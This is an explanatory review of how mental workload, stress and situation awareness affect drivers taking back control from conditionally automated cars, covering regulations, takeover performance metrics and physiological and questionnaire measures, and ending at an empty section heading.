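# Mental stress and cognitive load as predictors of takeover safety in automated vehicles

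## What happens when an automated car hands back control?

Some cars can drive themselves for part of a journey. On a motorway in good weather, the car steers, brakes and keeps its distance while the person in the driving seat reads or answers email. When the car meets something it cannot handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it signals that the person must drive. Researchers call this handover a takeover, and they want to know why some drivers manage it safely and others do not. Two possible explanations are the driver's mental workload (how much of their mental capacity is in use) and mental stress (how strained and aroused they are). A rival explanation is situation awareness, roughly whether the driver knows what is going on around the car.

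### Partial and conditional automation

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5, following SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 is the one that matters for takeovers.

At Level 2 (partial automation), the car can steer and control its speed for long stretches, but the driver supervises constantly and remains responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for such systems, requires the car to check that the driver has hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both. According to the regulation, this monitoring picks up only physical signs and cannot directly detect a wandering mind.

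At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car does all the driving under set road, speed and weather conditions. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, the driver does not have to watch the road or the system but must always be available to resume driving. Anything the driver does in the meantime besides watching the road is a non-driving task. Reading a magazine, for example, is an intended benefit of Level 3, though it would be misuse at Level 2.

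While the car drives itself, the driver may end up "out of the loop", no longer following the traffic and slower and clumsier when the car needs a human. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, trace this state both to being busy with something else and to passively watching for a long time, so even a driver who keeps watching the road can be affected.

Few people own a car that can do this. BMW's Level 3 system worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h and Mercedes-Benz's at up to 95 km/h. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), Mercedes had paused its system by February 2026 and BMW planned to drop its own that April, because the technology was expensive and useful in few situations. In November, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* still described both companies as out of Level 3 for the time being. Other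 carmakers are still developing such systems. Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) reports that General Motors will introduce an eyes-off system on an updated 2028 Escalade IQ. Volkswagen has begun Level 3 road tests in the Chinese city of Hefei, but its permit does not cover sales, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). With so few owners to observe, researchers have done most of their work in driving simulators.

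### One takeover, second by second

*UN Regulation No. 157* (UNECE, 2023) sets international rules for automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. In a car that meets them, a driver on a motorway may read a magazine but may not sleep or climb into the back. The car checks that someone is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened and has shown at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds.

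When roadworks come into range, for example, the car issues a takeover request (regulators write "transition demand" or "request to intervene") to signal that the driver must resume control. The request is usually a beep and a message on the dashboard. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down, but it must not stop in its lane unless the situation forces it to. Within four seconds, it must make the warning more insistent. Anything on the built-in screens cuts out at once, but other distractions, such as a paper magazine, remain.

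When drivers look up, they can grasp the gist of a scene within about a second, according to the research review in the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). Moving their hands and feet to the controls takes longer. The review cites an average of about 3 seconds for drivers to take control on real roads, and 5 to 8 seconds for people who had been playing on a tablet. What the driver is holding also matters. In the department's own simulator experiment, with 97 participants, even putting the lid back on a pen could delay a driver. People using a phone often kept using it as they started to drive, so their takeovers were measured as quick but were probably not safe.

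Drivers can take back control without understanding the scene. Under the UN rules, the automation ends when the driver holds the wheel and overrides the car by steering, braking or accelerating. It also ends when the driver just takes hold of the wheel, provided the car detects that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking mainly at the road ahead.

Drivers take longer to understand the traffic around them than to put a hand back on the wheel. In one laboratory study that the department describes, people watched clips of traffic on a three-lane road and then tried to reproduce the layout. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of viewing to do this adequately, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other vehicles were moving relative to their own. The task was harder than most takeovers, because a driver approaching roadworks can ignore many of the cars in view. Even so,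 a driver with a hand on the wheel at three seconds may still not know what is in the next lane. The department's eye-tracking supports this, as participants looked at the road and the speedometer after the request and rarely at the mirrors.

Next the driver chooses between braking and steering. Braking in lane depends mostly on knowing what is ahead, while moving over depends on knowing who is alongside and behind. Braking also gives the driver more time, but Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) note in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* that a driver who responds fast by braking hard leaves the car behind to cope. After the manoeuvre the driver has to match the speed of the traffic and hold a steady line in the lane, with little help from the car. The UN rules forbid an automatic switch to a lesser system that keeps steering or controlling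 speed, though the car may apply small steering corrections that fade away.

If the driver doesn't respond to the request to take over, the car waits at least ten seconds after the request, then begins to stop with its hazard lights on. The driver can still take over during the stop. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately.

The time budget is different from those ten seconds. It is the number of seconds between the request and the moment the car would reach the hazard or its operating limit. Liang and colleagues gave drivers seven seconds before the car would reach a crash scene, or about 194 metres at the road's limit of 100 km/h, and the drivers had to change lanes to get past. The Department for Transport gave participants 30 seconds, with no crash scene to avoid. In the seven-second case, a car that met the UN rules would have to brake or swerve on its own once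 a collision was imminent. Short-budget experiments therefore test a harsher event than drivers would be expected to face under the rules, and an effect of workload that appears at seven seconds may not appear at 30.

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal action. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver handles the car after the request. Researchers judge it from measures such as collision risk, harsh braking and the path driven.

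### Four states of a driver

Mental workload, or cognitive load, is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that current tasks use. Mental stress is a state of strain and bodily arousal that arises when demands seem threatening or hard to meet. Researchers usually infer it from heart or skin signals. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Spare capacity is the driver's capability for a task minus the task's demands. Drivers usually rate both themselves.

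Awareness, mental workload, capability and stress can vary separately, as drivers at a busy roundabout show. One driver, new to the town, has spotted every car and can tell that a white van is about to cut across, but is also counting exits, listening to the satnav and trying to find the right gear. That driver is aware but overloaded, with almost no spare capacity. The driver behind is calm and lightly loaded but has not noticed the cyclist on the left. A driving instructor in the same traffic has plenty of spare capacity because the instructor is more capable. Someone waiting to join is stressed about being late for a flight and has a pounding heart, although waiting takes hardly any thought.

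Researchers do not always distinguish between the four. For *Driver Psychology during Automated Platooning*, a doctoral thesis on cars that follow each other closely under automation, Heikoop (2017) searched the literature for claims about how such states affect one another and found 43 articles that made any. The thesis lists several names for what is essentially mental workload, and notes that the field has no generally accepted definition of it. Stress is no better defined, and Heikoop quotes the physiologist Hans Selye's remark that everyone knows what stress is, but nobody really knows.

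Five articles claimed that higher workload raises stress, and none claimed that it lowers stress. Four claimed that workload reduces situation awareness, while two claimed that workload increases it. Only one linked stress directly to situation awareness, claiming that stress harms it. In Heikoop's resulting model, workload affects attention and attention affects situation awareness, with no direct link between workload and awareness. These counts reflect what researchers believed a decade ago, and Heikoop warns that consensus does not make a claim true. But they do show how little researchers had established about stress in particular.

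The definitions of workload and spare capacity also overlap. Workload depends partly on task demands, which are one of the two components of spare capacity, so a study comparing the two concepts is not comparing independent things.

### What the theories predict

Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that people have several partly separate pools of mental resources, for seeing, hearing and thinking, and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same pool. Because driving is heavily visual, the theory predicts that reading will impair a takeover more than listening will, even if the two feel equally demanding. Azimi and colleagues cite work in which visual tasks such as reading cut drivers' glances at the road and led to slower, less stable takeovers than auditory tasks did. The theory also implies that the amount of workload is a weak predictor unless one knows the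 kind, and that much of the interference should end when the driver puts the task down but continue if the driver keeps hold of the phone.

Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The Department for Transport applies the model to takeovers. A driver first has to see the surroundings, perhaps by checking the mirrors, then work out why the takeover request came, then foresee what action the road will require. On this account, a takeover goes wrong because the driver's awareness of the situation is missing or mistaken, and responding quickly does not prevent this. Workload matters mainly because it interferes with that awareness. Under this model, there is little reason to expect a busier driver to do worse than another who understands the scene equally well.

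Ray Fuller's task-capability model gives exactly that reason. Fuller treats the difficulty of driving as a gap between two quantities:

spare capacity = task capability − task demand

Errors become more likely as the gap between the driver's ability and the demands of driving narrows. Drivers usually manage this gap themselves by slowing down or keeping further back when the road gets difficult. In a takeover, the driver starts with a speed and position set by the car and has a few seconds to handle the resulting demands. The model predicts that the same mental load will be harmless on an empty road and dangerous in dense traffic, and that a skilled driver will tolerate more of it than a novice. It also predicts that a driver can see the danger clearly and still carry out the manoeuvre badly.

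The last idea concerns arousal, meaning how alert and physically activated a person is. Performance should be best at moderate arousal and worse towards either drowsiness or panic. Psychologists often call this the Yerkes–Dodson law, after a 1908 experiment on mice, so it applies only loosely to drivers. Heikoop's model includes a related curve, in which very low and very high workload both cause stress. Low arousal is a concern in automated cars. In an experiment that the Department for Transport cites, 27% of people supervising the automation showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 6% of those who watched videos or read.

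Given that finding, the arousal account and Wickens's multiple resource theory make different predictions. A driver who has watched an uneventful road for forty minutes has no competing task, so according to multiple resource theory alone, they should be well placed to take over. According to the arousal account, they are poorly placed, and a driver with a mildly engaging task might do better. Endsley's model could support either prediction, depending on whether the driver was still taking in what they saw on the road.

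Endsley and Fuller disagree about the driver who is aware but overloaded. A study can test this by measuring awareness and workload (or spare capacity) in the same takeovers, then checking whether the workload measure still predicts the outcome after controlling for awareness. Endsley's model is sufficient if workload adds nothing to the prediction, while a substantial contribution would favor Fuller's. The test depends on how accurately both are measured, and the result may differ between takeover time and takeover quality.

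The arousal idea is harder to test. If both low and high extremes of arousal impair performance, a study that fits a straight line to the data from all its drivers may find no relation between arousal and performance even though a strong one exists. An equally serious problem is that researchers can treat almost any result as confirmation unless they specify the best level of arousal beforehand. They can classify calm drivers who do badly as under-aroused and agitated drivers who do badly as over-aroused.

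Timing complicates all of these predictions. Workload from a game of Tetris exists before the takeover request, while the workload of finding a gap in traffic begins after it. Stress after the request is especially hard to interpret because the emergency may cause both the stress and the poor driving. Azimi and colleagues note that shorter warnings are associated with higher physiological arousal and leave drivers less time to work out what is happening. A racing heart might therefore be harming the driver's performance, or it might only show that the driver had very little time.

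## How is the safety of a takeover measured?

Researchers judge takeover quality by how close the car came to a collision, how sharply the driver braked or steered, and how smooth a path the car followed.

Researchers have not settled on one way of measuring the speed or quality of a takeover. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers that reported at least one measure of each. Seventeen used the minimum time to collision, 19 used the spread of the car's position in its lane, and seven counted collisions. Researchers also ended takeover time at different points, some when the steering wheel had turned a quarter of a degree and others at 10 degrees. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) still found researchers using the terms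 inconsistently. It ends takeover time at the driver's first conscious input, which generally means more than 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake-pedal travel.

Thresholds like these change the results. Happee, Gold and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres*, re-analysed 243 simulated events in which drivers had to get round a blocked motorway lane. They detected braking in 180 events with a threshold of 2% of pedal travel, but in 96 with a threshold of 30%.

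### Collisions and near misses

The simplest measure is whether the car hit something, but collisions are rare in most simulator experiments. Agrawal and Peeta (2021), in *Evaluating the impacts of driver's pre-warning cognitive state on takeover performance*, observed three crashes in 287 runs. If the runs were independent, the true crash rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%, a range far too wide for comparing calm drivers with stressed ones. Happee and colleagues observed four collisions in the 166 events that followed automated driving and none in the 77 in manual driving, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.3). Two of the four drivers had stopped close to the obstacle and then hit it while trying to steer around it at low speed, which is a different failure from reacting too late.

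Researchers can get more crashes by making the event harder. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, hid a stationary car behind the vehicle in front, revealed it eight seconds before impact, and sent two faster cars up the left-hand lane. They adapted the scenario from an earlier study in which 59% of participants collided with another vehicle. When crashes are that common, whether the driver collided can serve as the only measure of takeover quality, as it did in their experiment. But the crash rate then depends at least as much on the scenario as on the drivers, so neither 1% nor 59% is an estimate of how often real takeovers would end in a crash.

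Most researchers use a surrogate instead, meaning a quantity that stands in for crashes by capturing near misses. The usual one is time to collision:

time to collision (s) = gap to the obstacle (m) ÷ closing speed (m/s)

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, which is the car's own speed if the obstacle is stationary. Researchers take the lowest time to collision between the takeover request and the end of the manoeuvre, and a higher minimum means a safer takeover. Happee and colleagues cite a handbook's rules of thumb that a driver can no longer evade in practice below 1 second, that evasion is dangerous below 1.6 seconds, and that drivers feel no danger at 2.5 seconds.

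This formula ignores any braking already under way. Enhanced time to collision includes it. For a car travelling at speed v, at distance d from a stationary obstacle and braking at a constant rate b:

enhanced time to collision (s) = (v − √(v² − 2bd)) ÷ b

At 100 km/h and a distance of 125 metres, the ordinary time to collision is 4.5 seconds. If the driver is already braking at 2 m/s², the enhanced time to collision is about 5.6 seconds. If the driver is braking hard enough to stop short, the enhanced measure is undefined because no collision will occur. Happee and colleagues found that the two measures had nearly the same minimum in practice, and preferred the simpler one.

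Researchers must also decide when the obstacle stops being a danger during a lane change, and this less obvious choice makes more difference. Happee and colleagues compared two end points: the moment the whole front of the car is in the new lane, and the moment the car first points clear of the obstacle. The minimum time to collision was on average 1.5 seconds higher with the second, so two studies could report 2 seconds and 3.5 seconds for the same drive. *Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* (2020) uses a third end point, when the centre of the car reaches the lane boundary.

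A surrogate measure can show that one group of drivers left less margin than another in the same scenario, but not how likely either group would be to crash on a real road. Happee and colleagues wanted records of everyday driving to check that low surrogate values are associated with more crashes.

### Harsh responses and untidy paths

Response intensity is the force of the driver's reaction. The common measures are peak deceleration and peak sideways acceleration, both in metres per second squared (m/s²), and the peak angle of the steering wheel in degrees. Because braking and cornering share the grip of the same tyres, researchers often combine the two accelerations:

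resultant acceleration = √(braking² + sideways²)

In Happee and colleagues' data, the peak of this combined measure almost entirely reflected braking (a correlation of 0.96) and had no significant relation to the sideways peak. A study that reports only the combined measure may therefore miss harsh steering. Steering wheel angle is also an imperfect measure, because the same angle turns some cars more sharply than others. Some drivers avoided the obstacle by turning the wheel as little as 3 degrees.

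Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³. If two drivers both reach 5 m/s², the one who stamps on the pedal produces much more jerk than the one who presses it gradually. Researchers usually treat high jerk as a sign of discomfort or aggressive driving.

Trajectory quality concerns the path. The most common measure is the standard deviation of lane position, in metres:

SDLP = √(Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ÷ (n − 1))

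Here yᵢ is the car's sideways position at each of n moments and ȳ is its average position. A low value means a steady line. The measure suits driving in a single lane, but even a perfect lane change moves the car about 3.5 metres sideways and gives a high value. Happee and colleagues considered it hardly relevant to rapid evasive manoeuvres and instead used overshoot (how far the car went past the centre of the new lane) and clearance (the smallest distance between the car and the obstacle, with less than 0.25 metres counting as critical). Other researchers count steering reversals, where the driver turns the wheel one way and then back by some minimum angle. More reversals suggest a less settled driver.

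Interpreting path measures also requires knowing the road layout. In 18% of Happee and colleagues' events, the car strayed onto the hard shoulder. This was harmless, but some of those drivers would have hit a barrier if one had been there instead.

### Why a late start looks bad on every measure

A simple calculation shows that the measures are not independent. It assumes the seven-second time budget from Liang, Kästle and colleagues' experiment, which is about 194 metres at 100 km/h, and a driver who stays in lane and stops just short of the obstacle.

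The car's speed v is 27.8 m/s. If it keeps that speed until the driver brakes t seconds after the request, the distance left is v × (7 − t). Stopping within a distance d takes a steady deceleration of v² ÷ 2d, so:

deceleration needed = v ÷ (2 × (7 − t))

| Braking begins after | Distance left | Time to collision at that moment | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 125 m | 4.5 s | 3.1 m/s² |
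| 4 s | 83 m | 3.0 s | 4.6 m/s² |
| 5.5 s | 42 m | 1.5 s | 9.3 m/s² |

The first 1.5 seconds of extra delay adds 1.5 m/s² to the braking needed, and the next 1.5 seconds adds 4.7. The braking needed is then close to the car's limit, which was about 11 m/s² for the simulated car in Happee and colleagues' data. Real brakes also take time to build up force, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

A driver who starts late must brake harder to avoid the obstacle, however skilled they are. So if stressed drivers in an experiment reacted later, braked harder and came closer to a collision, all three results might reflect a single effect, the delay.

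Happee and colleagues found that drivers coming out of automation first braked or steered 0.64 seconds later than drivers who had been in control all along, and that they steered harder. After the researchers adjusted for the time remaining at that first action, the difference in steering was no longer significant. The difference in minimum time to collision remained, so the delay did not fully explain it. Among the automated drives, the time of the first action accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in minimum time to collision (r ≈ −0.46).

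### Taking over early and acting late

Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, distinguished when drivers took control from when they responded to the danger. They put 75 drivers in a simulator and, while the car drove itself, covered the road with varying amounts of artificial fog or gave the drivers a task. Then the view cleared, and a flashing symbol was the cue to check the road and intervene if necessary, which is a weaker prompt than a takeover request. In the critical events, the car ahead started braking at 5 m/s² three seconds later, and a driver who did nothing would hit it three seconds after that.

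Takeover time ended when the driver switched off the automation, and action time ended when the driver began to brake or steer in a way clearly meant to avoid the crash. Drivers who had seen the road throughout took over after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been looking at thick fog with nothing else to do. Every group began avoiding the collision at about the same time, between 4.7 and 5.1 seconds. The drivers with a clear view took control sooner, then waited to see what would happen.

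Of the 124 events that Louw and colleagues analysed, 16 ended in a collision. A long takeover time did not predict which ones. Late avoidance did, when they judged lateness by the urgency of the situation and not by the clock. Their measure of urgency was time to collision turned upside down:

inverse time to collision (per second) = closing speed ÷ gap

Inverse time to collision rises as the gap closes, and it roughly tracks how fast the car ahead appears to grow in the driver's view. All the drivers who crashed began evasive action after it had passed about 0.3 per second, when they had less than about 3.3 seconds to impact. Most drivers acted before that point.

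Everyone who crashed had only braked, while some drivers who acted just as late avoided a crash by steering. A rough calculation explains the difference. To stop for a stationary obstacle, a driver needs a time to collision of at least v ÷ 2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, so the time needed increases with speed. Moving sideways by a distance y takes about √(2y ÷ a) seconds at any speed, where a is now the lateral acceleration. At 100 km/h, with 5 m/s² available for either, a driver needs a time to collision of 2.8 seconds to stop but only about 1.2 seconds to move over by 3.5 metres. In practice, steering takes longer because the lateral acceleration has to build up, and it only helps if the next lane is free.

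0.3 is not a general safety limit. In the worked example, the car reaches it 3.7 seconds after the request, when braking at 4.2 m/s² would still stop the car in time. Louw and colleagues' drivers had less room because the car ahead was still slowing down. All 16 collisions happened in each driver's first critical event, so surprise probably played a part. The researchers had to leave out 11 cases in which drivers braked and steered so hard that they skidded, so the analysis is missing some of the worst car control. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a fast takeover is safe.

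### When hard braking is the right response

Braking too gently can lead to a collision. If the driver in the table who starts braking after four seconds brakes at 4.6 m/s², the car stops in time, but at 3 m/s² it is still doing 59 km/h when it reaches the obstacle. Many researchers nevertheless assume that gentler reactions are better. *ViE-Take*, a dataset paper on emotion and takeovers, treats smaller accelerations as smoother and safer, so braking at 3 m/s² gets the better mark for response intensity.

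Traffic can make braking necessary too. In *PADA-AD Test*, Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022) designed a standard set of 12 simulator scenarios so that researchers could compare results. Eight have an obstacle in the driver's lane, and in four of those a faster car is approaching from behind in the lane the driver needs to enter. The driver has to brake and let it pass before changing lanes. Swerving at once avoids the braking but cuts off the other car.

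In *Quantifying Take-over Quality*, Loosveld (2019) tried to allow for this by comparing each driver with a computer doing the same takeover. Twenty-five Porsche employees drove a simulator at 130 km/h towards roadworks, with time budgets of 5, 7 or 20 seconds, and with or without a faster car approaching in the left-hand lane. A trajectory planner from Volkswagen then drove the same six scenarios. Every 40 milliseconds it compared about 15,000 possible next states of the car, favouring progress along the road and penalising acceleration, jerk, steering and closeness to other objects.

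When the planner had seven seconds and a clear left-hand lane, it hardly changed speed. Its peak longitudinal acceleration (speeding up or slowing down) was 0.76 m/s², compared with an average peak of 2.66 m/s² for the drivers. When the faster car was approaching, the planner braked at up to 3.35 m/s² to let it pass, and the drivers' average peak was 6.01 m/s². The time budget was the same in both scenarios, but the right amount of braking was more than four times as high in the second. Some drivers in the second scenario moved over early without slowing, and the car behind had to make an emergency stop. These drivers still did very well on measures of their own deceleration and their time to collision with the roadworks.

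Loosveld turned the comparison into a safety score from 0 (as good as the planner or better) to 1 (a crash). The score combines the minimum time to collision, the distance to the edge of the road, the distance to the overtaking car and how hard that car had to brake. Comfort gets a separate score. For time to collision, the penalty grows slowly as the minimum falls to 1.5 seconds and steeply below that. If the planner's minimum was 3 seconds, a driver with a minimum of 2 seconds scores about 0.17 and one with a minimum of 1 second scores 0.5.

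Comparing drivers with the planner is fairer than using a fixed standard, but the planner does not drive perfectly. It had full information from the moment of the request, while people needed about 0.9 seconds just to look at the road. Engineers chose its settings based on recordings of human driving. Given 20 seconds, it changed lanes later than most participants and so left a smaller time to collision. A driver's score therefore partly reflects how much their style differs from the planner's.

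### The Takeover Performance Index

Another approach is to merge the indicators into one score. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) lists three such scores. For the Takeover Controllability Rating, trained raters watch video of the takeover and grade it on a standard sheet. The Takeover Performance Score combines how the driver guided the vehicle, perceived the situation and rated it. Agrawal and Peeta's Takeover Performance Index (TOPI) uses only driving measures.

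Agrawal explains in *Understanding the Cognitive and Psychological Impacts of Emerging Technologies on Driver Decision-Making* that TOPI was created because most researchers analyse measures such as minimum time to collision and maximum deceleration one at a time, as if they were unrelated. TOPI combines several indicators of collision risk, response intensity and trajectory quality. The abstracts imply that a higher score means a better takeover, but they do not list all the indicators or give their weights. The weights matter because braking hard in an emergency would raise the score if the index mostly measured collision risk, but lower it if the index mostly measured response intensity.

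A combined measure can still count one delay several times. In their follow-up paper, *Evaluating the impacts of situational awareness and mental stress on takeover performance* (2021), Agrawal and Peeta write that TOPI only "partly" accounts for the links between its indicators.

A single score also does not show how the driver earned it. In a simple index that averages three marks out of ten, a driver who brakes hard and stops well short of an obstacle might get 9 for collision risk, 3 for response intensity and 6 for trajectory. A driver who drifts gently past the obstacle with centimetres to spare might get 3, 9 and 6. Both average 6, although the second driver nearly crashed. Similarly, Agrawal and Peeta found that drivers whose heart rate rose more after the warning had lower TOPI scores, but the score alone cannot show whether those drivers came closer to a collision, braked harder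 or steered a worse path.

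## How are stress, workload and situation awareness measured?

Researchers cannot observe stress, workload or situation awareness directly, so they infer them from drivers' own ratings, performance on side tasks, and signals such as heartbeat, sweat and eye movements. Sensors can record these signals, including the rise in heart rate that Agrawal and Peeta linked to lower scores.

### Creating and rating workload

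Experimenters usually create workload with a task that they can make harder in steps. A standard choice is the n-back task, in which a person sees or hears a series of items and responds according to the item n places back. Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers’ State and Task Performance*, showed drivers digits on a phone while the car drove itself, and the drivers answered aloud. For the digits 4, 7, 1, 9 and 3, the correct answers would be:

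| Digit shown | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-back answer | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 1-back answer | – | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| 2-back answer | – | – | 4 | 7 | 1 |

At harder levels of the n-back task, people must hold and keep replacing more digits in memory, while the looking and speaking stay much the same. The task therefore isolates mental load well, but it is a poor imitation of a phone call or a novel, which can also be gripping or upsetting.

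A harder task does not always increase a driver's cognitive load. Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues (2022), in *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, distinguish cognitive demand, which the task imposes, from cognitive load, which is the driver's mental response to it. Drivers in the study by Melnicuk and colleagues left the most answers blank on the 2-back task, and any who had stopped trying were under less load than the task was meant to produce.

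One way to check is to ask. The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the weighted version, which *Measurement of Brain Function of Car Driver Using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy (fNIRS)* describes, people first compare the scales two at a time, 15 pairs in all, and pick the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight. They then rate each scale from 0 to 100:

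workload = Σ(weight × rating) ÷ 15

If a driver picks mental demand in all five of its pairs and rates it at 80, that scale adds 5 × 80 ÷ 15, or about 27 points, to the workload score.

Sriranga, Lu and Birrell (2023), in *A Systematic Review of In-Vehicle Physiological Indices and Sensor Technology*, point out that such ratings assume people can tell when their workload has gone up. They also describe a version for drivers, the Driving Activity Load Index. Melnicuk and colleagues used it, and the overall scores rose with the difficulty of the n-back. But one of its six scales is situational stress, so a high score may partly reflect stress. The drivers also gave only one set of ratings for the automated stretch, the handover and the manual driving afterwards, so load before the takeover request cannot be separated from load after it.

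### The detection response task

The detection response task measures cognitive load as it occurs. Every three to five seconds, the driver sees a light, feels a vibration or hears a tone, and presses a button strapped to a finger. According to *Detection-Response Task* (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018), a press counts as a hit if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the stimulus. Slower presses and more misses indicate that other tasks are taking up more of the driver's attention. Researchers compare results with and without the task they are studying.

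The detection response task can pick up small differences in cognitive load. *The Tactile Detection Response Task* (Young, Hsieh and Seaman) found that responses to a vibration slowed by 90 milliseconds in the laboratory and 135 milliseconds on the road when people moved from a 0-back to a 1-back task. *Sensitivity of Detection Response Task (DRT) to the Driving Demand* (Bruyas and Dumont) found that responses also slow when driving gets harder, so the result reflects total load.

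The detection task gives drivers something extra to do, and Stojmenova and Sodnik report that drivers trying to hold a constant speed varied their acceleration more while doing it. The task also yields little data in an emergency, because only one to three stimuli fit into a seven-second takeover and the driver needs both hands. It is therefore better suited to automated driving before the takeover request than to the takeover itself.

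A slow button press does not imply slow braking. In simulator research for Nilsson's *Effects of cognitive tasks on car drivers' behaviors and physiological responses* (2022), mental tasks impaired drivers' behaviour at intersections but did not delay their response to a car braking in front of them. Nilsson's explanation is that the growing image of the car ahead triggers braking automatically.

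### Heart, skin and brain

Researchers measure heart rate with electrodes on the chest or with an optical sensor that detects the pulse of blood under the skin. Two sets of nerves control heart rate. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) reports that the parasympathetic nerves, which slow the heart, act within a second, while the sympathetic nerves, which speed it up as part of the fight-or-flight response, take more than five seconds. In a takeover with a seven-second time budget, the sympathetic effect therefore begins less than two seconds before the car would reach the hazard.

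Even at rest, the time between heartbeats varies slightly. This heart rate variability tends to fall under load. The usual measure over short periods is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. Suppose four intervals between beats last 800, 810, 790 and 805 milliseconds. The successive differences are 10, −20 and 15. Squaring them gives 100, 400 and 225, which average 241.7, and the square root of that is the answer:

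RMSSD = √((10² + 20² + 15²) ÷ 3) ≈ 15.5 ms

A single mistimed beat can distort RMSSD in a short recording. If the sensor registered the beat between the last two intervals 50 milliseconds late, those intervals would become 840 and 755, and RMSSD would rise to about 52. The conventional recording lasts five minutes, though some researchers have proposed periods as short as ten seconds. At 75 beats a minute, a seven-second takeover contains about nine beats. Breathing also affects RMSSD, because the heart speeds up on each breath in and slows on each breath out. A driver who answers an n-back task aloud may therefore change the reading just by talking.

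Electrodes on the hand or foot measure skin conductance, which is how easily a small current passes through the skin. Conductance rises as sweat fills the ducts. Only the sympathetic nerves control this sweating, so the signal is a fairly pure indicator of arousal, but it does not distinguish fear from effort or excitement. The signal has a slowly drifting level and brief bursts that follow particular events. Nilsson and colleagues note that deep breaths and body movements also cause bursts, and that one to three a minute occur at rest for no apparent reason.

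Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, with a resolution of milliseconds. Researchers measure the strength of particular rhythms. Theta waves (about 4 to 7 cycles a second) over the front of the head tend to strengthen under mental load, but also with fatigue and after surprises. Alpha waves (8 to 12 cycles a second) are harder to interpret. *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats weaker alpha as a sign of higher load, whereas Nilsson and colleagues cite driving experiments in which alpha grew stronger during mental tasks. In Nilsson and colleagues' own experiment, neither rhythm differed significantly between n-back levels. Blinks and muscle movements also produce voltages, which researchers have to remove from the recording.

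Functional near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the scalp to estimate blood oxygen levels in the outer brain. Mental work draws more blood to the front of the brain, but this takes several seconds. Like skin conductance, the measure may therefore register an emergency only when the driver is already dealing with it.

### Measuring what the driver knows

The most direct test of situation awareness is to stop the simulator and question the driver. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the drive, hides the scene and asks questions such as where the nearest car was and what it was about to do. The answers can cover all three levels of Endsley's model, and the experimenter can check them against what was really there. But the method relies on memory, and if the experimenter freezes a takeover halfway, it is no longer possible to measure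 how well the driver would have finished it. Experimenters can avoid this by stopping at the moment of the takeover request or by testing awareness in a separate event, though the awareness and driving scores then come from different moments.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids the interruption. Drivers rate ten items afterwards, usually from 1 to 7. Three items concern demand: how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four concern supply: how alert the driver was, how hard they concentrated, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare. The last three concern understanding: how much information the driver had, how good it was and how familiar the situation felt. The score is:

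awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

SART adds a driver's ratings for understanding and supply, then subtracts the rating for demand. If two drivers both total 15 for understanding and 20 for supply, but one rates demand at 10 and the other at 18, they score 25 and 17 although they understood the scene equally well. The demand items resemble a workload questionnaire, and the supply items include both arousal and spare capacity. A study that compares SART with workload as predictors of safety is therefore partly comparing two measures of workload, and cannot cleanly settle the disagreement between Endsley and Fuller. Drivers may also rate themselves highly because they don't realize they missed a cyclist.

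*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024) used a simpler rating in which drivers graded their awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds. That is frequent for a questionnaire, but the interval is still several times longer than the time most experiments give drivers to take over.

Eye trackers continuously record where the driver is looking. Researchers commonly use this record to calculate the percentage of time that the driver's eyes are on the road and how widely they move from side to side (the horizontal spread of gaze). A driver who never looks at the left-hand lane cannot have seen what is in it, but a driver who does look may still fail to notice what is there.

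### 102 drivers, eight takeovers each

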